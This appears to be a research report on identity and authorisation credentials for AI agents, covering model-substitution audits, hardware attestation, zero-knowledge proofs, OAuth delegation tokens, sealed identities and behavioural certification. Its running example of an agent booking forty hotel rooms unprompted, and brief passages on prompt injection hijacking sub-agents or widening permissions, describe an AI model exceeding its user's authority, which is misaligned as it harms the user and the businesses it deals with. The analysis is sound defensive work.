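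The check works because the person who computes the digest also runs the file. The hotel does neither; it receives requests from an agent on the travel company's server, which may send prompts to a model on the developer's server. Either company could quote the correct digest while running something else. The developer's signature on the weights doesn't help, because anyone can copy it and it covers only the file, not any output.

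*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes the problem from a customer's point of view. The provider advertises a model that has a particular probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The customer sees only the responses, and has to decide from them whether they came from that distribution or from another model's. The provider may have switched models on purpose or by accident.

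A dishonest provider can save money by substituting a smaller model, which costs less to run. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes providers that could send only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model, a substitution that a customer cannot detect from any single response.

### An audit of resold models

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for model substitution among what they call shadow APIs. These services resell access to well-known models without documenting where that access comes from, often at a discount or in countries where the developers do not sell. They found 17 such services in use across 187 academic papers. Individuals who disclosed no clear identity ran 15 of the services.

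The researchers tested eight models on each of three popular services, for a total of 24 endpoints. They sent each endpoint a fixed set of questions and used software to compare the answers with those of known models. Eleven endpoints matched the wrong model, and another three matched the right one but differed from it more than they should have. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 looked most like GLM-4-9B, a small open model, and two sold as DeepSeek's reasoning model looked like its ordinary chat model.

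To measure the method's error rates, the researchers set up six endpoints of their own, three running the claimed model and three running a substitute. The method wrongly flagged endpoints running the claimed model 3% of the time and missed substitutions 5% of the time. At a 3% false-positive rate, testing 24 endpoints that all ran the claimed model would produce fewer than one false positive on average, so false positives cannot explain eleven failures.

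The error rate may be higher outside the laboratory, though. An honest provider may add standing instructions or change settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. *API-TAIL* shows that such choices shift all of a model's answers at once. *AgentProv* (2026) found that standing instructions cause text-based tests to wrongly flag honest providers for substitution. It also mentions an earlier audit that flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, and some of those results may also have had innocent explanations. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat a match with another model as supporting evidence, not as proof of what was running or of an intent to deceive.

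Gemini-2.5-flash's accuracy on medical examination questions fell from 83.82% on Google's own service to about 37% on the three other services, even though all three appeared to run the correct model. The researchers could not establish why. A credential that correctly named the model would still have given a customer false confidence in its answers.

An audit can help catch a careless or greedy provider, but it yields only probabilities about a past period. Zhang and colleagues warn that an endpoint that passes an audit may later run something else. The hotel would need evidence produced by the computation itself to establish which model was used for a particular booking.

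### Evidence from the processor

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* evaluates one source of such evidence, the trusted execution environment. This is a protected area inside a processor, in which a program can run while even the owner of the machine cannot read or change its memory. The manufacturer places a private key in each chip and certifies the matching public key. Hardware attestation uses that key to tell an outsider what is running:

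1. The hotel's server sends the travel company's machine a random number.
2. The processor computes a digest of the software in the protected area. It signs a report containing this digest, the random number and a public key that the protected software has just created.
3. The hotel's server checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and compares the digest with one that the software's publisher has released.
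4. The hotel's server opens an encrypted connection using the public key in the report, so that only the protected software can read its messages and reply.

The random number stops the company from reusing an old report. To also prove which model is running, the protected software must compute a digest of the weights as it loads them and include the digest in the report. The hotel can compare this with the digest that the developer signed, so the developer can keep the weights secret. Since most models run largely on graphics processors, those need the same protection.

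The hotel now has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which in effect becomes an issuer of credentials. It must also trust that nobody has extracted the key from the chip, even though the travel company or its cloud provider has the machine and may have a motive to cheat. The digest of the software identifies exactly which program is running, but the hotel can know what that program does only if someone has inspected its code.

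The agent's software usually runs on one machine and the model on another, so the hotel would need a report from each. The travel company could produce only the first, and would have to get the second from the developer and pass it on.

### Proof by mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation was done correctly without revealing its private inputs or requiring special trust in the processor. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, use such proofs in a system called BAID, which is meant to show that a registered user is operating an agent and that the agent is running the registered code.

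BAID runs the agent's program in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which records every step and turns the record into a proof. Let *P* be the program, *x* its public inputs, *w* its private inputs and *y* its output. The proof establishes two things together:

*P*(*x*, *w*) = *y* and Commit(*P*) = *C*

The commitment *C* works like a digest of the program. If someone changes the program, its commitment no longer equals *C*, and they cannot produce a valid proof for the registered agent. This protects against a stolen signing key, which an ordinary signature cannot do. A thief with the travel company's key can sign requests from any program, but cannot use the key to prove that the registered program made them.

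The agent's identifier combines the commitment with a digest of its profile, the user's identifier and a name. The user registers the agent's identifier on a blockchain, a public ledger where anyone can look it up. A session has three phases. In the first, the agent proves that a face captured by the camera resembles the registered owner's. In the second, it proves that its profile, which holds its settings, its rules and the owner's facial data, matches the registered digest. The third phase covers the work itself and repeats for each turn. In each turn, the agent consults the model and acts on the reply. Every new proof includes a check of the one before, so nobody can remove or reorder a step.

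After the forty bookings, this record could show that the model asked for one room and that the travel company's program then sent the request forty times, in which case the fault would lie in the program. If the record showed that the model had asked for forty rooms, the investigation would turn to the model, its instructions or the user.

BAID's proof does not cover the model. Its program calls a remote model, such as one of OpenAI's, and treats the reply as an input. The system tries to prove that the reply came from a server with a valid certificate for api.openai.com. Even if it succeeds, the proof does not show which weights produced the reply. An agent connected to one of the shadow APIs could prove that its answers came from that service, but not which model produced them.

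Lin and colleagues assume that the underlying cryptography is secure, but that an attacker may have stolen keys and may control the network and the machine on which the agent runs. Two parts of the design look weaker against such an attacker than Lin and colleagues claim.

One is the face check. The proof covers a comparison between two lists of numbers, one from the profile and one supposedly from the camera, but it doesn't cover the camera itself. Someone who controls the machine and has the profile could submit the stored list as both inputs and get a perfect match.

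An encrypted web session does not by itself prove where the model's reply came from. The server signs only the opening exchange, and after that both sides protect their messages with shared secret keys. The client can therefore invent a reply and encrypt it exactly as the server would. In some systems, a third party holds part of the key or watches the traffic to prevent this, but Lin and colleagues describe no such party. It would be simpler for the developer to sign each reply together with the name of the model version. The hotel would then have the developer's word about the model instead of proof, but the developer could not later deny having given it.

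The researchers measured the cost on an Apple M1 computer with 16 GB of memory.

| Phase | Running the program | Making the proof | Checking the proof | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face check | 9 ms | 15.00 s | 14 ms | 238 KB |
| Profile check | 13 ms | 31.35 s | 28 ms | 488 KB |
| Turn 1 | 17 ms | 40.14 s | 43 ms | 737 KB |
| Turn 2 | 19 ms | 37.68 s | 74 ms | 987 KB |
| Turn 3 | 15 ms | 38.29 s | 93 ms | 1,236 KB |

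Making a proof took roughly 1,700 to 2,600 times as long as running the program. Proving the whole three-turn session took about two minutes and 43 seconds, while the hotel could check the last proof in under a tenth of a second. The paper's appendix lists the proof size as a constant 150 to 250 KB, but in the measurements it grew by about 250 KB with every turn. If these rates held, a 50-turn session would need over half an hour of proving and end with a proof of about 13 MB.

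Faster hardware would reduce these times, but the test programs ran for less than a fiftieth of a second, and a large model does vastly more arithmetic than those programs to produce each answer. Proving the model's own computation in the same way would be a far bigger task than anything Lin and colleagues measured. For now, protected processors look like the more practical way to show which weights are running, while a proof like BAID's could suit the smaller program around the model when a transaction is large enough to justify the wait.

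Operators also pay to register and update agents, because BAID uses Ethereum, a blockchain that charges for computation in units called gas. Registering an agent took 507,763 units and updating one took 128,837, so an operator that changed its software daily would pay for an update each time.

### What counts as a version

Two travel companies could both give the hotel reliable proof that their agents use the same set of weights. One company might instruct the model to confirm every booking with the customer, while the other lets it book without asking. They might also give the model different tools, such as one that only searches for rooms or one that pays for them. Only an agent that can pay for rooms and doesn't have to check with the customer is likely to book forty of them unprompted.

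A digest of the weights can also miss a change to the model itself. Operators often fine-tune a model by training a small additional file, called an adapter, and leaving the original weights alone, so the model's behaviour changes but the digest of the original file does not. Conversely, rounding the weights to save memory, called quantisation, changes every digest, though the model may behave almost as before.

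A credential for an agent's version would therefore need a manifest with separate entries for the weights, any adapter, the standing instructions, the tools, the settings and the surrounding software. The developer could sign the entry for the weights, and the operator could sign the rest. Separate entries would let the hotel see which part had changed since the agent's last visit. An operator could keep its instructions private by publishing only their digest, as long as it added some random text before hashing them. Otherwise, a competitor could guess the wording and check the guess against the digest.

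A digest shows that something has changed but not whether the change matters. Correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions alters the digest as completely as deleting the line that requires confirmation. If every alteration called for a new credential, operators would issue them constantly and relying services would stop paying attention. The following division seems reasonable:

| Change | Does the digest of the original weights change? | Suggested treatment |
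|---|---|---|
| The developer retrains the model | Yes | New credential |
| The operator adds or replaces an adapter | No | New credential |
| The operator quantises the weights | Yes | New credential that refers to the original model |
| The agent gains a tool that can spend money or contact people | No | New credential |
| The operator changes a rule about confirmation or spending | No | New credential |
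| The operator corrects wording or fixes a minor bug | No | New entry in a public log, same credential |
| A user makes a request, or the agent reads a web page | No | Entry in the operator's private records |

User requests and web pages may have caused the forty bookings, but they have to stay out of the credential because they differ in every session and no issuer can know them in advance. For the same reason, an operator that inserts the date or the customer's name into its standing instructions should hash the template, not the finished text.

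Even a complete manifest might not let an investigator reproduce the incident. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same weights can give different outputs for the same input. The investigator would need a record of the exchange between the program and the model, which only the operator or the developer is likely to have kept.

The operator will usually be the only party able to decide, at the time, which changes are minor. It has an incentive to call an important change a correction to avoid the trouble of a new credential. Logging the digest of every version, including the minor ones, limits this. In a dispute, a court can order the operator to produce the old instructions, and their hash can be compared with the log. The operator could still refuse or claim to have lost the file, but it could not substitute more careful instructions written after the event.

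## Can a credential show who instructed the agent without exposing that person?

Even a complete record of the travel company's software would not show the hotel whether the user had asked for one room or forty, so the hotel needs evidence of what the user allowed. But a credential that provides this evidence can also reveal the user's identity and plans to the hotel and to every other service the agent visits.

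### Borrowed logins

The quickest way to let an agent act for someone is to give it that person's password, or a browser where they are already logged in. This is impersonation. If the agent books hotel rooms this way, the hotel's log contains only the user's name, just as it would if the user had booked them. Under delegation, the agent has its own identity and presents a token that names both the user and the agent.

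According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, which draws on public comments about agent identity, people often let agents impersonate them by giving them their personal and work passwords. A company can insist on separate accounts for its employees' agents, but a hotel has little control over its customers' agents. NIST expects consumers to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also the easy one. FIDO, which sets login standards, is looking at ways to give agents login credentials bound to their users, but this work is at an early stage.

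Agents that operate a browser as a person would are an even harder case. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025, for the OpenID Foundation) notes that these agents bypass the permission checks that services build into their software interfaces. Delegation therefore helps only if the service supports it and the operator chooses to use it.

### How OAuth lends access

OAuth 2.0 is the usual way to give software limited access to an account without giving it the password. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, use the example of an online calendar that needs to read a user's itinerary from an airline. The process is roughly as follows:

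1. The calendar service sends the user to an authorisation server that the airline trusts.
2. The user logs in there and approves the request.
3. The server gives the calendar service an access token. This usually has an expiry time and a scope, which is a list of permissions such as reading the itinerary.
4. The calendar service presents the token whenever it needs the itinerary, even if the user is offline.

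OpenID Connect extends OAuth to logins. An OpenID provider, such as Google, checks who the user is and issues an ID token containing information about that person. Many websites use this system to let people sign in with an account they already have elsewhere.

An authorisation server also assigns a client ID to the software that requests access, but this ID may reveal little about an agent. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, has let software register for an ID automatically. South warns that such an ID may not be traceable to any developer or company. Flanagan reports that a joint session at IETF 127 discussed a further ambiguity. People who work on OAuth have not always distinguished a piece of software from one running instance of it.

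### Two names in one token

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, sets out a standard way to record delegation, which the IETF published in 2020 as RFC 8693. Software sends an authorisation server one token and receives a different one in return. The request must include a subject token, which represents the person for whom the software is making the request. It may also include an actor token, which represents whoever will do the work.

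If the software sends only a subject token, the new token identifies only the user. Any service that receives it will treat the holder as that user, which is impersonation. If the software also sends an actor token, the server can issue a token with the user in the `sub` (subject) field and the agent in the `act` (actor) field. The user's original token can also have a `may_act` field identifying an agent allowed to act for the user, so the server can reject others.

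When an agent passes work to another agent, the server can put the new agent in `act` and nest the previous one inside it. The outermost name is the current actor, and the innermost is the earliest. Jones and colleagues require services to ignore the earlier actors when deciding whether to grant access, so those names are useful mainly as a history after an incident.

Providers can still fill in these fields in different ways. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual proposal to the IETF, notes that existing standards lack a consistent way to represent delegated actors across token types. It would reserve `client_id` for the registered software, `sub` for the person who gave permission and `act` for whoever is using that permission. Without an agreement like this, the hotel would have to learn the conventions of every provider whose tokens it accepted.

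### Joining the user to the agent

South and colleagues build a fuller credential on top of OAuth and OpenID Connect. It should let a service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent acting for a particular person, and that this person has allowed the action. The user logs in to an OpenID provider, registers the agent there, and issues a delegation token, after which the agent has three tokens.

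| Token | Issuer | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | OpenID provider | Information about the user, as in an ordinary login |
| Agent-ID token | OpenID provider | The agent's identifier and, optionally, its documentation, abilities, limitations and links to other systems |
| Delegation token | User | References to the other two tokens, the permissions and their limits, an expiry time or a place to check for revocation, and optionally the agent's goal and an address for logs |

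The references can be digests of the ID tokens. If a thief attaches the delegation token to a different agent, the digest will not match that agent's ID. A thief who copies all three tokens could still use them, unless the agent must also sign each request with a private key linked to the tokens. NIST recommends an existing method for this, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP).

A credential that states an agent's limitations can prevent accidents as well as abuse. In one of South and colleagues' examples, a doctor's agent logs in to a medical portal with ordinary credentials. The portal gives it a patient's full record, including a specialist's video assessment, but the agent can read only text. The agent bases its diagnosis on the rest of the record and adds a routine caveat that the doctor overlooks. If the credential had described the agent as text-only, the portal could have requested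 human review of the video.

In this design, the user signs the delegation token, whereas in RFC 8693 an authorisation server issues it. The difference could matter in a dispute, because a server's signature shows that the server recorded a permission, while a signature made with the user's own key is evidence that the user, or at least someone with the user's device, gave it.

South and colleagues suggest that model companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could act as OpenID providers for their agents, since they already know their users. If such a company also issued the delegation tokens, each token would record the company's account of what the customer had allowed, which the customer might dispute. For users to sign the tokens themselves, their phones would need to hold a key and show them clearly what they were signing.

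Google's Agent Payments Protocol applies a similar idea to shopping. As South describes it, the user signs an Intent Mandate containing the general instruction, and later a Cart Mandate approving a particular purchase. If the user has approved the task in advance, the agent may create the Cart Mandate itself, as long as the purchase exactly meets the Intent Mandate's conditions. A Cart Mandate created this way provides no new evidence of what the user wanted, so any dispute will depend on the wording of the original instruction.

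### Turning an instruction into rules

People give instructions in sentences, but software usually enforces permissions with exact rules. South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as drafting a financial report, from limits on resources, such as which folders the agent can open. They prefer to rely on resource limits. An attacker who misleads the model still cannot make it open a folder that the file system blocks, whereas a plain-language ban on using "sensitive data" depends on how the model interprets those words.

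They combine the two as follows:

1. The user writes that the agent may read and change the directories about "projectAlpha" but may not open the financial folders.
2. A language model turns this into formal rules that list the project's resources and deny access to "financials2023".
3. The user checks the rules, corrects them if necessary and approves them.

After approval, ordinary software enforces the rules, so the risk lies in how the model translates the user's instructions into rules. South and colleagues acknowledge that a user may miss an error, especially in a long set of rules, and that an attacker could use prompt injection to make the model write broader permissions than the user intended. Rules can also fall out of date when someone adds a folder. The researchers do not measure how accurately models translate such instructions.

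Even a short instruction can be ambiguous. If a user allows "up to $800" for a trip, it is unclear whether this includes baggage fees or a city tax paid on arrival. The formal rule has to settle the question, and the user may not notice how. An operator should therefore keep the original sentence with the rules, because nobody can use a token that contains only the rules to check whether they match what the user said.

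### Booking a trip for $800

Suppose the user allows the travel company's assistant to book a flight and a hotel in Lisbon for up to $800 in total. The assistant finds a flight for $480 and asks another company's sub-agent to search for hotels. The sub-agent finds a room for $320, and the assistant books it. If both the assistant and the hotel trust an authorisation server at id.example, the tokens could look like this:

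| Field | Assistant's trip token | Sub-agent's search token | Assistant's hotel booking token |
|---|---|---|---|
| `iss`, the issuer | id.example | id.example | id.example |
| `sub`, the user | user-4821 | user-4821 | user-4821 |
| `act`, the actor | assistant-17 | finder-3, with assistant-17 nested inside | assistant-17 |
| `aud`, the service that may accept it | id.example | hotel.example | hotel.example |
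| `scope`, the permitted actions | Search and book flights and hotels | Search hotels | Book a hotel |
| Spending limit | $800 in total | No spending | $320, one booking |
| `exp`, the expiry | After 24 hours | After 10 minutes | After 5 minutes |

RFC 8693 has no field for a spending limit. NIST mentions an extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that allows more detailed permissions than a simple scope. The sub-agent's token needs no such detail, and its contents could be as short as this:

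```
{
  "iss": "https://id.example",
  "aud": "https://hotel.example",
  "sub": "user-4821",
  "scope": "hotels:search",
  "exp": 1799748600,
  "act": {
    "sub": "finder-3",
    "act": { "sub": "assistant-17" }
  }
}
```

The `exp` value is 10:10 UTC on 12 January 2027, in seconds since the start of 1970. To get this token, the assistant sends the server its trip token as the subject token and the sub-agent's own token as the actor token. The server must decide whether to accept finder-3, which the user has probably never heard of. The user approved the assistant, but may or may not have meant to let it choose helpers.

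The authority should narrow at this point. If a malicious web page hijacks the sub-agent, the sub-agent can search one hotel's rooms for ten minutes but can't book any. If the assistant had shared a token valid for purchases, the hijacked sub-agent could have spent the user's money. The trip token is safer because it works only at id.example, where the assistant exchanges it for more limited tokens.

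Token Exchange does not guarantee this narrowing. It says that a new token might have a narrower scope, but leaves the decision to the server. The exchange also leaves the two tokens unlinked, so cancelling the trip token would not automatically cancel the search token.

The $800 limit is harder to enforce than the others because it covers purchases from different companies. The hotel can refuse to charge more than $320, but it can't see what the assistant paid for the flight. If the server issued separate $800 tokens for the airline and the hotel, each company could stay within its limit and the user could owe $1,600. Either the server has to divide the budget between them or a payment provider has to keep the total, and in both cases one party learns about every purchase on the trip.

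South also describes tokens that an agent can narrow without asking a server. With the Macaroon and Biscuit formats, the assistant could add a restriction to its own token, such as "search only", and pass the restricted token to the sub-agent, which could add more restrictions but not remove any. Skipping the server is faster and gives it less information about the user's activities, but tokens become harder to withdraw and nobody keeps track of the $800.

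The sub-agent's company may also describe permissions differently. South and colleagues propose that the receiving agent restate its instructions as precise rules in its own system, for the user or the first agent to approve. In their example, an accounting agent turns a general request for financial data into read-only access to two columns of one dataset. If the first agent approves the rules, though, the user may never see them.

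### What the hotel can check

The hotel can establish some of these facts from the booking token and has to take others on trust.

| Question | What the hotel can establish |
|---|---|
| Did id.example issue this token? | Yes, from the signature |
| Does it allow a booking here, now, at this price? | Yes, from the audience, scope, expiry and limit |
| Is the sender really assistant-17? | Only if the sender proves that it holds a key linked to the token |
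| Who is user-4821? | Only what id.example knows and is willing to disclose |
| Is the whole trip within $800? | No |
| Did the user want this hotel? | No |
| Has an attacker redirected the assistant? | No |

The hotel also depends on id.example for the history of the delegation behind the sub-agent's search. South argues that a service at the end of a chain must be able to verify every step back to the user. The nested names in a Token Exchange token don't meet this standard by themselves. The server signs the whole token, but the assistant and the sub-agent don't sign their own entries, so the hotel cannot detect a mistake in the server's record of the delegation.

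If the hotel had accepted forty bookings under this token, which allows only one, the token would be evidence that both the travel company's software and the hotel's had ignored the user's limit. Whether the user would still have to pay is a legal question, but they would be in a much better position than if the log contained only their login.

### Problems the standards bodies have not solved

South concludes that existing OAuth methods work well when a single organisation controls the accounts, the agent and the tools, as when an employee's assistant reads the company's own databases. They work less well across organisations, which may have no common server, or when agents delegate to other agents. There is also no widely used protocol for an agent that several people share. If a chief financial officer's agent answers questions in a group chat, it can read salary data because its owner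 can, and may reveal it to colleagues who aren't allowed to see it. A token with one name in `sub` doesn't help, because the agent should be limited to what every member of the chat is allowed to see.

Asking the user to approve each step is not a general solution. South and NIST both warn of consent fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests approve them without reading. The record of approval is then little evidence of what the person wanted. South prefers to set limits in advance and ask only about unusual or risky actions, for instance by messaging the user's phone while the agent waits. For the Lisbon trip, the agent could ask one question if the cheapest suitable room cost $350.

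NIST's concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) consists mostly of questions. It asks how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how to bind its identity to a human's, and how to trace its actions back to a human's authorisation in a way that nobody can later deny. It also asks how to limit an agent to the access it needs when its developers can't fully predict what it will do.

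The NCCoE's initial project covers only agents within organisations and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. An agent from an unfamiliar travel company is external to the hotel, so the project would not address the hotel's problem at first. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a conference session about them. The NCCoE has released a summary of the comments, but its demonstration project is still being planned.

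The follow-up post expresses confidence that existing standards can support many uses of agents. For chains of agents, it cites specifications such as Transaction Tokens, whose developers are exploring how to pass permissions from one agent to the next and narrow them along the way. It offers less for consumers, whose agents the hotel is most likely to deal with.

### Linking one person's agents

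The tokens for the Lisbon trip all contain user-4821. If the airline, the hotel and a pharmacy each receive that identifier, they or a data broker can combine their records. Flanagan raised this concern after IETF 127. People already face tracking across websites, but an agent's requests can also reveal its user's goals and constraints. Flanagan's example is a person who needs a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out.

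None of the companies involved needs all of that information. Yet South and colleagues suggest that a delegation token could include a summary of the agent's goal, so that the service can direct the agent to the right page. Even the budget is sensitive, because a hotel that knows a guest can spend $800 has a reason to offer its more expensive rooms first. The search token above therefore contains no amount.

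OpenID Connect can reduce linking through pairwise pseudonyms, which are different user identifiers for different services. A provider can create them with a hash function *H* and a secret that only the provider knows:

`sub` = *H*(service, account, secret)

The hotel receives the same string each time the user returns, so it can recognise a regular customer. The airline receives a different string, and the two companies cannot match the strings without the provider's help.

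The pseudonym provides little privacy if something else in the token is the same everywhere. If assistant-17 works for only one person, its identifier links that person's activities just as well as user-4821 does. So does a signing key that the agent uses on every site, which is why Meunier and Major advise against tying Web Bot Auth keys to individuals. An agent could prevent this linking by using a separate identifier and key for each service.

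But separate identifiers make it harder to stop a bad agent. In Chan, Kolt and colleagues' example of an agent that spams forums, it would look like a different agent to each forum. Only someone who could link the identifiers would know that the complaints were about the same agent.

Pseudonyms also can't hide information that a transaction requires. A hotel normally needs a guest's name at check-in, and a card number or email address may link the booking to other purchases. The user gains more privacy during the search, when the agent may contact twenty hotels and book only one. The other nineteen don't need to know who is travelling. Jones and colleagues recommend including only the minimum necessary data in a token, which may mean keeping the user anonymous or pseudonymous.

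South and colleagues acknowledge that the OpenID provider handles every login and can therefore track an agent across all the services it visits. Pairwise pseudonyms hide the user's activities from the services, but not from the provider, which creates the pseudonyms.

### Showing part of a credential

One way to keep the provider out of each transaction is to give the user or agent a credential to store and present directly. The W3C's Verifiable Credentials standard defines a format for such credentials. South and colleagues note that they can support selective disclosure, in which the holder reveals some claims and withholds the rest.

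A simple version uses the hashes and signatures described earlier. The issuer adds a different random string to each claim, such as the user's name, date of birth or whether they are over 18, hashes each result and signs the list of digests. To prove that the user is over 18, the agent shows the hotel the signed list, the over-18 claim and its random string. The hotel hashes the claim with the string and checks that the digest is on the list. Because the hotel doesn't have the other random strings, it can't work out the other claims by hashing guesses and comparing them with the list.

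Two hotels that receive the same signed list can still tell that they have dealt with the same user. To prevent this, the issuer can give the agent many copies with different random strings, each to be used once. South and colleagues also mention zero-knowledge proofs and anonymous credentials, which could let an agent prove that it has a permission without revealing its identity. Fitting these methods into existing identity standards and regulations is still a significant challenge. South and colleagues add that Verifiable Credentials would need further work to match OpenID Connect's established tools for refreshing and revoking tokens.

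Selective disclosure suits a service that only needs to know whether an action is allowed. Flanagan observes that proving an agent has authority does not necessarily require identifying the person who granted it. But if the agent then causes damage, a hotel, for example, has nobody to contact if it holds only an anonymous proof of permission.

### An identity under seal

A sealed identity is a compromise in which the hotel receives a pseudonym and someone else keeps a record of whom it refers to, disclosing it only under stated conditions. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe such a design in the online magazine AI Frontiers, based on an August 2026 workshop with 25 participants from universities, AI companies, standards and regulatory bodies, and industry.

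Under the proposal, an agent must register with a third party and link itself to a principal, the person or company responsible for it. It then receives a pairwise pseudonymous identifier. A service can ignore this identifier, confirm that it exists, or ask the registry for particular details, such as the scope of the agent's authority. A hotel might require no identifier for a search but a confirmed one for a booking, while a bank might require the principal's name before a large transfer.

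A neutral third party could hold the sensitive information, including the link between the identifier and the principal, in what Hadfield and colleagues call a data escrow. If the agent's actions had caused harm, the third party would disclose some or all of this information in response to due process of law. After the forty bookings, the hotel would take the identifier and its booking records to a court and ask for an order to reveal the principal's name.

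An outside registry may add little for the travel company's customers, because the company already knows who they are and a court can order it to identify them. If the company put a pseudonym in `sub`, it would hold the sealed identity itself. An outside registry is more useful if the operator has gone out of business or won't cooperate, or if a person runs an agent at home.

The registry can reveal only the identity it recorded. If a criminal registered with a stolen identity, as Fox Tempest very likely did, the court order would lead to the person whose identity was stolen. Stricter identity checks would make stolen identities harder to use, but would require the registry to hold more personal data.

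### Who can break the seal

Hadfield and colleagues leave some doubt about when the registry would identify someone. They write that services and third parties could trace an agent to its principal by sending the registry requests "as necessary", but also that the escrow would release sensitive data only through due process. If a complaint is enough to get a name, a business could identify critics or competitors' customers by alleging harm. Requiring a court order would protect users better, but the hotel might wait months for the name.

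SpruceID's *Who Sent This Agent?*, from a talk at the same workshop, proposes giving the role to "identity trusts", regulated intermediaries such as banks, fiduciaries or independent organisations. They would issue agents' credentials and identify the person behind an agent only under legal process, roughly as banks already handle customer information. SpruceID builds digital identity systems for governments, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. But it also warns against letting a government agency both issue the credentials and run the system that processes them, because the agency could then see every transaction.

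A bank that kept the identities might also see many of the transactions if it handled the agent's payments. The keeper of the identities should therefore learn as little as possible about how agents use them. The hotel could check a signed credential without contacting the keeper, which would learn about the booking only if the hotel later asked for the name.

Making the keeper unable to look up names alone protects users better than having it promise not to. The keeper could encrypt each name and split the decryption key with an independent body, so that identifying a user would require both. A thief who broke into one of them would get nothing useful, and a dishonest employee would need an accomplice at the other. A government that could compel both could still identify users, so placing the two bodies in different countries would help, although it would also slow access for courts with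 a good reason to ask. Publishing the number of disclosures, and notifying each person identified unless a court forbids it, would make abuse easier to notice.

The hotel's loss may also be too small to justify going to court. The keeper could forward the hotel's claim to the user without naming the user to the hotel, and allow perhaps two weeks for a reply. Many users would presumably settle or explain what happened, especially if they had asked for only one room. The hotel would need a court order only for users who did not reply.

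## Can a credential certify how an agent will behave?

A sealed identity could help the hotel find the user after an agent makes forty unwanted bookings. But when the bookings arrive, the hotel would rather know whether the agent tends to make such mistakes. A behavioural certification is meant to provide that information. It is an issuer's statement that an agent passed specified tests or meets a specified standard of conduct.

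The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), which NIST received that March, argues that an agent's identity is incomplete without a verified record of safe behaviour. An agent can log in correctly, stay within its permissions and record every action, and still harm someone. For example, an agent with permission to read a customer's financial records can give that customer bad investment advice.

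Under the proposal, an independent auditor would certify the agent, and an authorisation server would check the certificate before issuing a token for sensitive work. Agents with higher-grade certificates would need human approval less often. The Box Commons, a trade association in formation, is developing such certificates, so it has a stake in the idea. But the gap it describes is real, because the booking token for the Lisbon trip showed the hotel what the assistant was allowed to do but not how reliably it did those things.

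The proposal covers two kinds of claim that need different evidence. Many of the safeguards auditors would check are ordinary software around the model, such as session limits and filters that remove personal data. An auditor can establish with some confidence that a limit exists and works. It is much harder to certify that the model will give sensible advice within that limit, because that is a prediction.

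### What the tests measure

The most modest design certifies only what has happened to an agent. Chan, Kolt and colleagues imagine a user who is about to share sensitive information with someone else's agent. A trusted third party, such as the operator or an auditor, searches the agent's interaction history for prompt injections. If it finds none, it adds a certification to the agent's ID.

The hotel could ask for this check just before taking payment. The result would cover the particular instance the hotel was dealing with, which a laboratory test of the model cannot do. However, the search may miss an attack, and the result is out of date as soon as the agent reads another web page. The third party also sees the whole history, including whatever the user has told the agent. Alternatively, Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggest that an auditor could run behavioural tests on the agent just before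 payment and link the results to its ID.

*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to certify an agent's abilities. The issuer first sends the agent a new prompt and checks the reply for a watermark, a hidden pattern that shows which model wrote the text. The issuer then tries each tool the agent claims to have, runs standard benchmarks suited to the agent's field, and signs the scores.

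Their example credential gives an agent 0.785 out of 1 on a benchmark called AgentBench, with a link to the full report. The component scores are 0.82 for planning, 0.75 for using shopping tools, 0.68 for operating a computer and 0.89 for lateral thinking. The overall score is the plain average of these four, so the agent's high score for lateral thinking offsets its lower score for operating a computer.

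The marks an agent loses on such a score could reflect harmless errors or wrong purchases, and the hotel has no obvious cutoff for refusing an agent. The score also measures ability rather than restraint. Booking forty rooms takes some competence, and an agent that scores badly on shopping tools might never manage it.

Because the scores may be old, Xu and colleagues add a live challenge, which one agent puts to another before they do business. If the hotel used an agent of its own to deal with the travel company's assistant, the check would run as follows:

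1. The hotel's agent sends a random number. The assistant signs it together with its credentials, and the hotel's agent checks the signatures, the issuers and the expiry dates.
2. The hotel's agent sets a small task with fresh text and a deadline. In the paper's example, the assistant must summarise the text, look up the date with one tool and compute a hash of the text with another.
3. If the task depends on an earlier conversation, both agents hash their records of it and compare the results. A mismatch shows that the records differ, perhaps because the assistant has lost part of its memory.

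The whole check took about 13.5 seconds at every load the researchers tried, from one pair of agents to 50 pairs at once. Checking identity took about 6.5 seconds, mostly waiting for the blockchain that holds the agents' public keys, and the small task took about as long. Registering an agent took 15.37 seconds and would have cost about $0.88 on the main Ethereum network. A hotel could accept these delays for a large booking, but not for every search. The hotel most needs to know whether agents with higher scores cause fewer problems, and the experiments did not test this.

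Xu and colleagues also conclude that an attacker has a negligible chance of passing the live challenge with a false state. This looks too strong for the third step. An attacker who has taken over the assistant controls its signing key and has a copy of the conversation, so they can sign the correct hash regardless of what else the model has read. The comparison can detect an honest agent that is out of sync with the conversation, but not one that a malicious web page has redirected.

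Ramil and colleagues measure the agent during its ordinary work instead. In their ABCD framework, named after its four layers of identity, the behavioural fingerprint is a set of figures such as response time, refusal rate and average trade size, collected over a period such as 30 days. The software compares each figure *a* with its usual value, and raises an alarm if any of them differs by more than a set tolerance *τ*:

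|observed(*a*) − baseline(*a*)| > *τ*(*a*)

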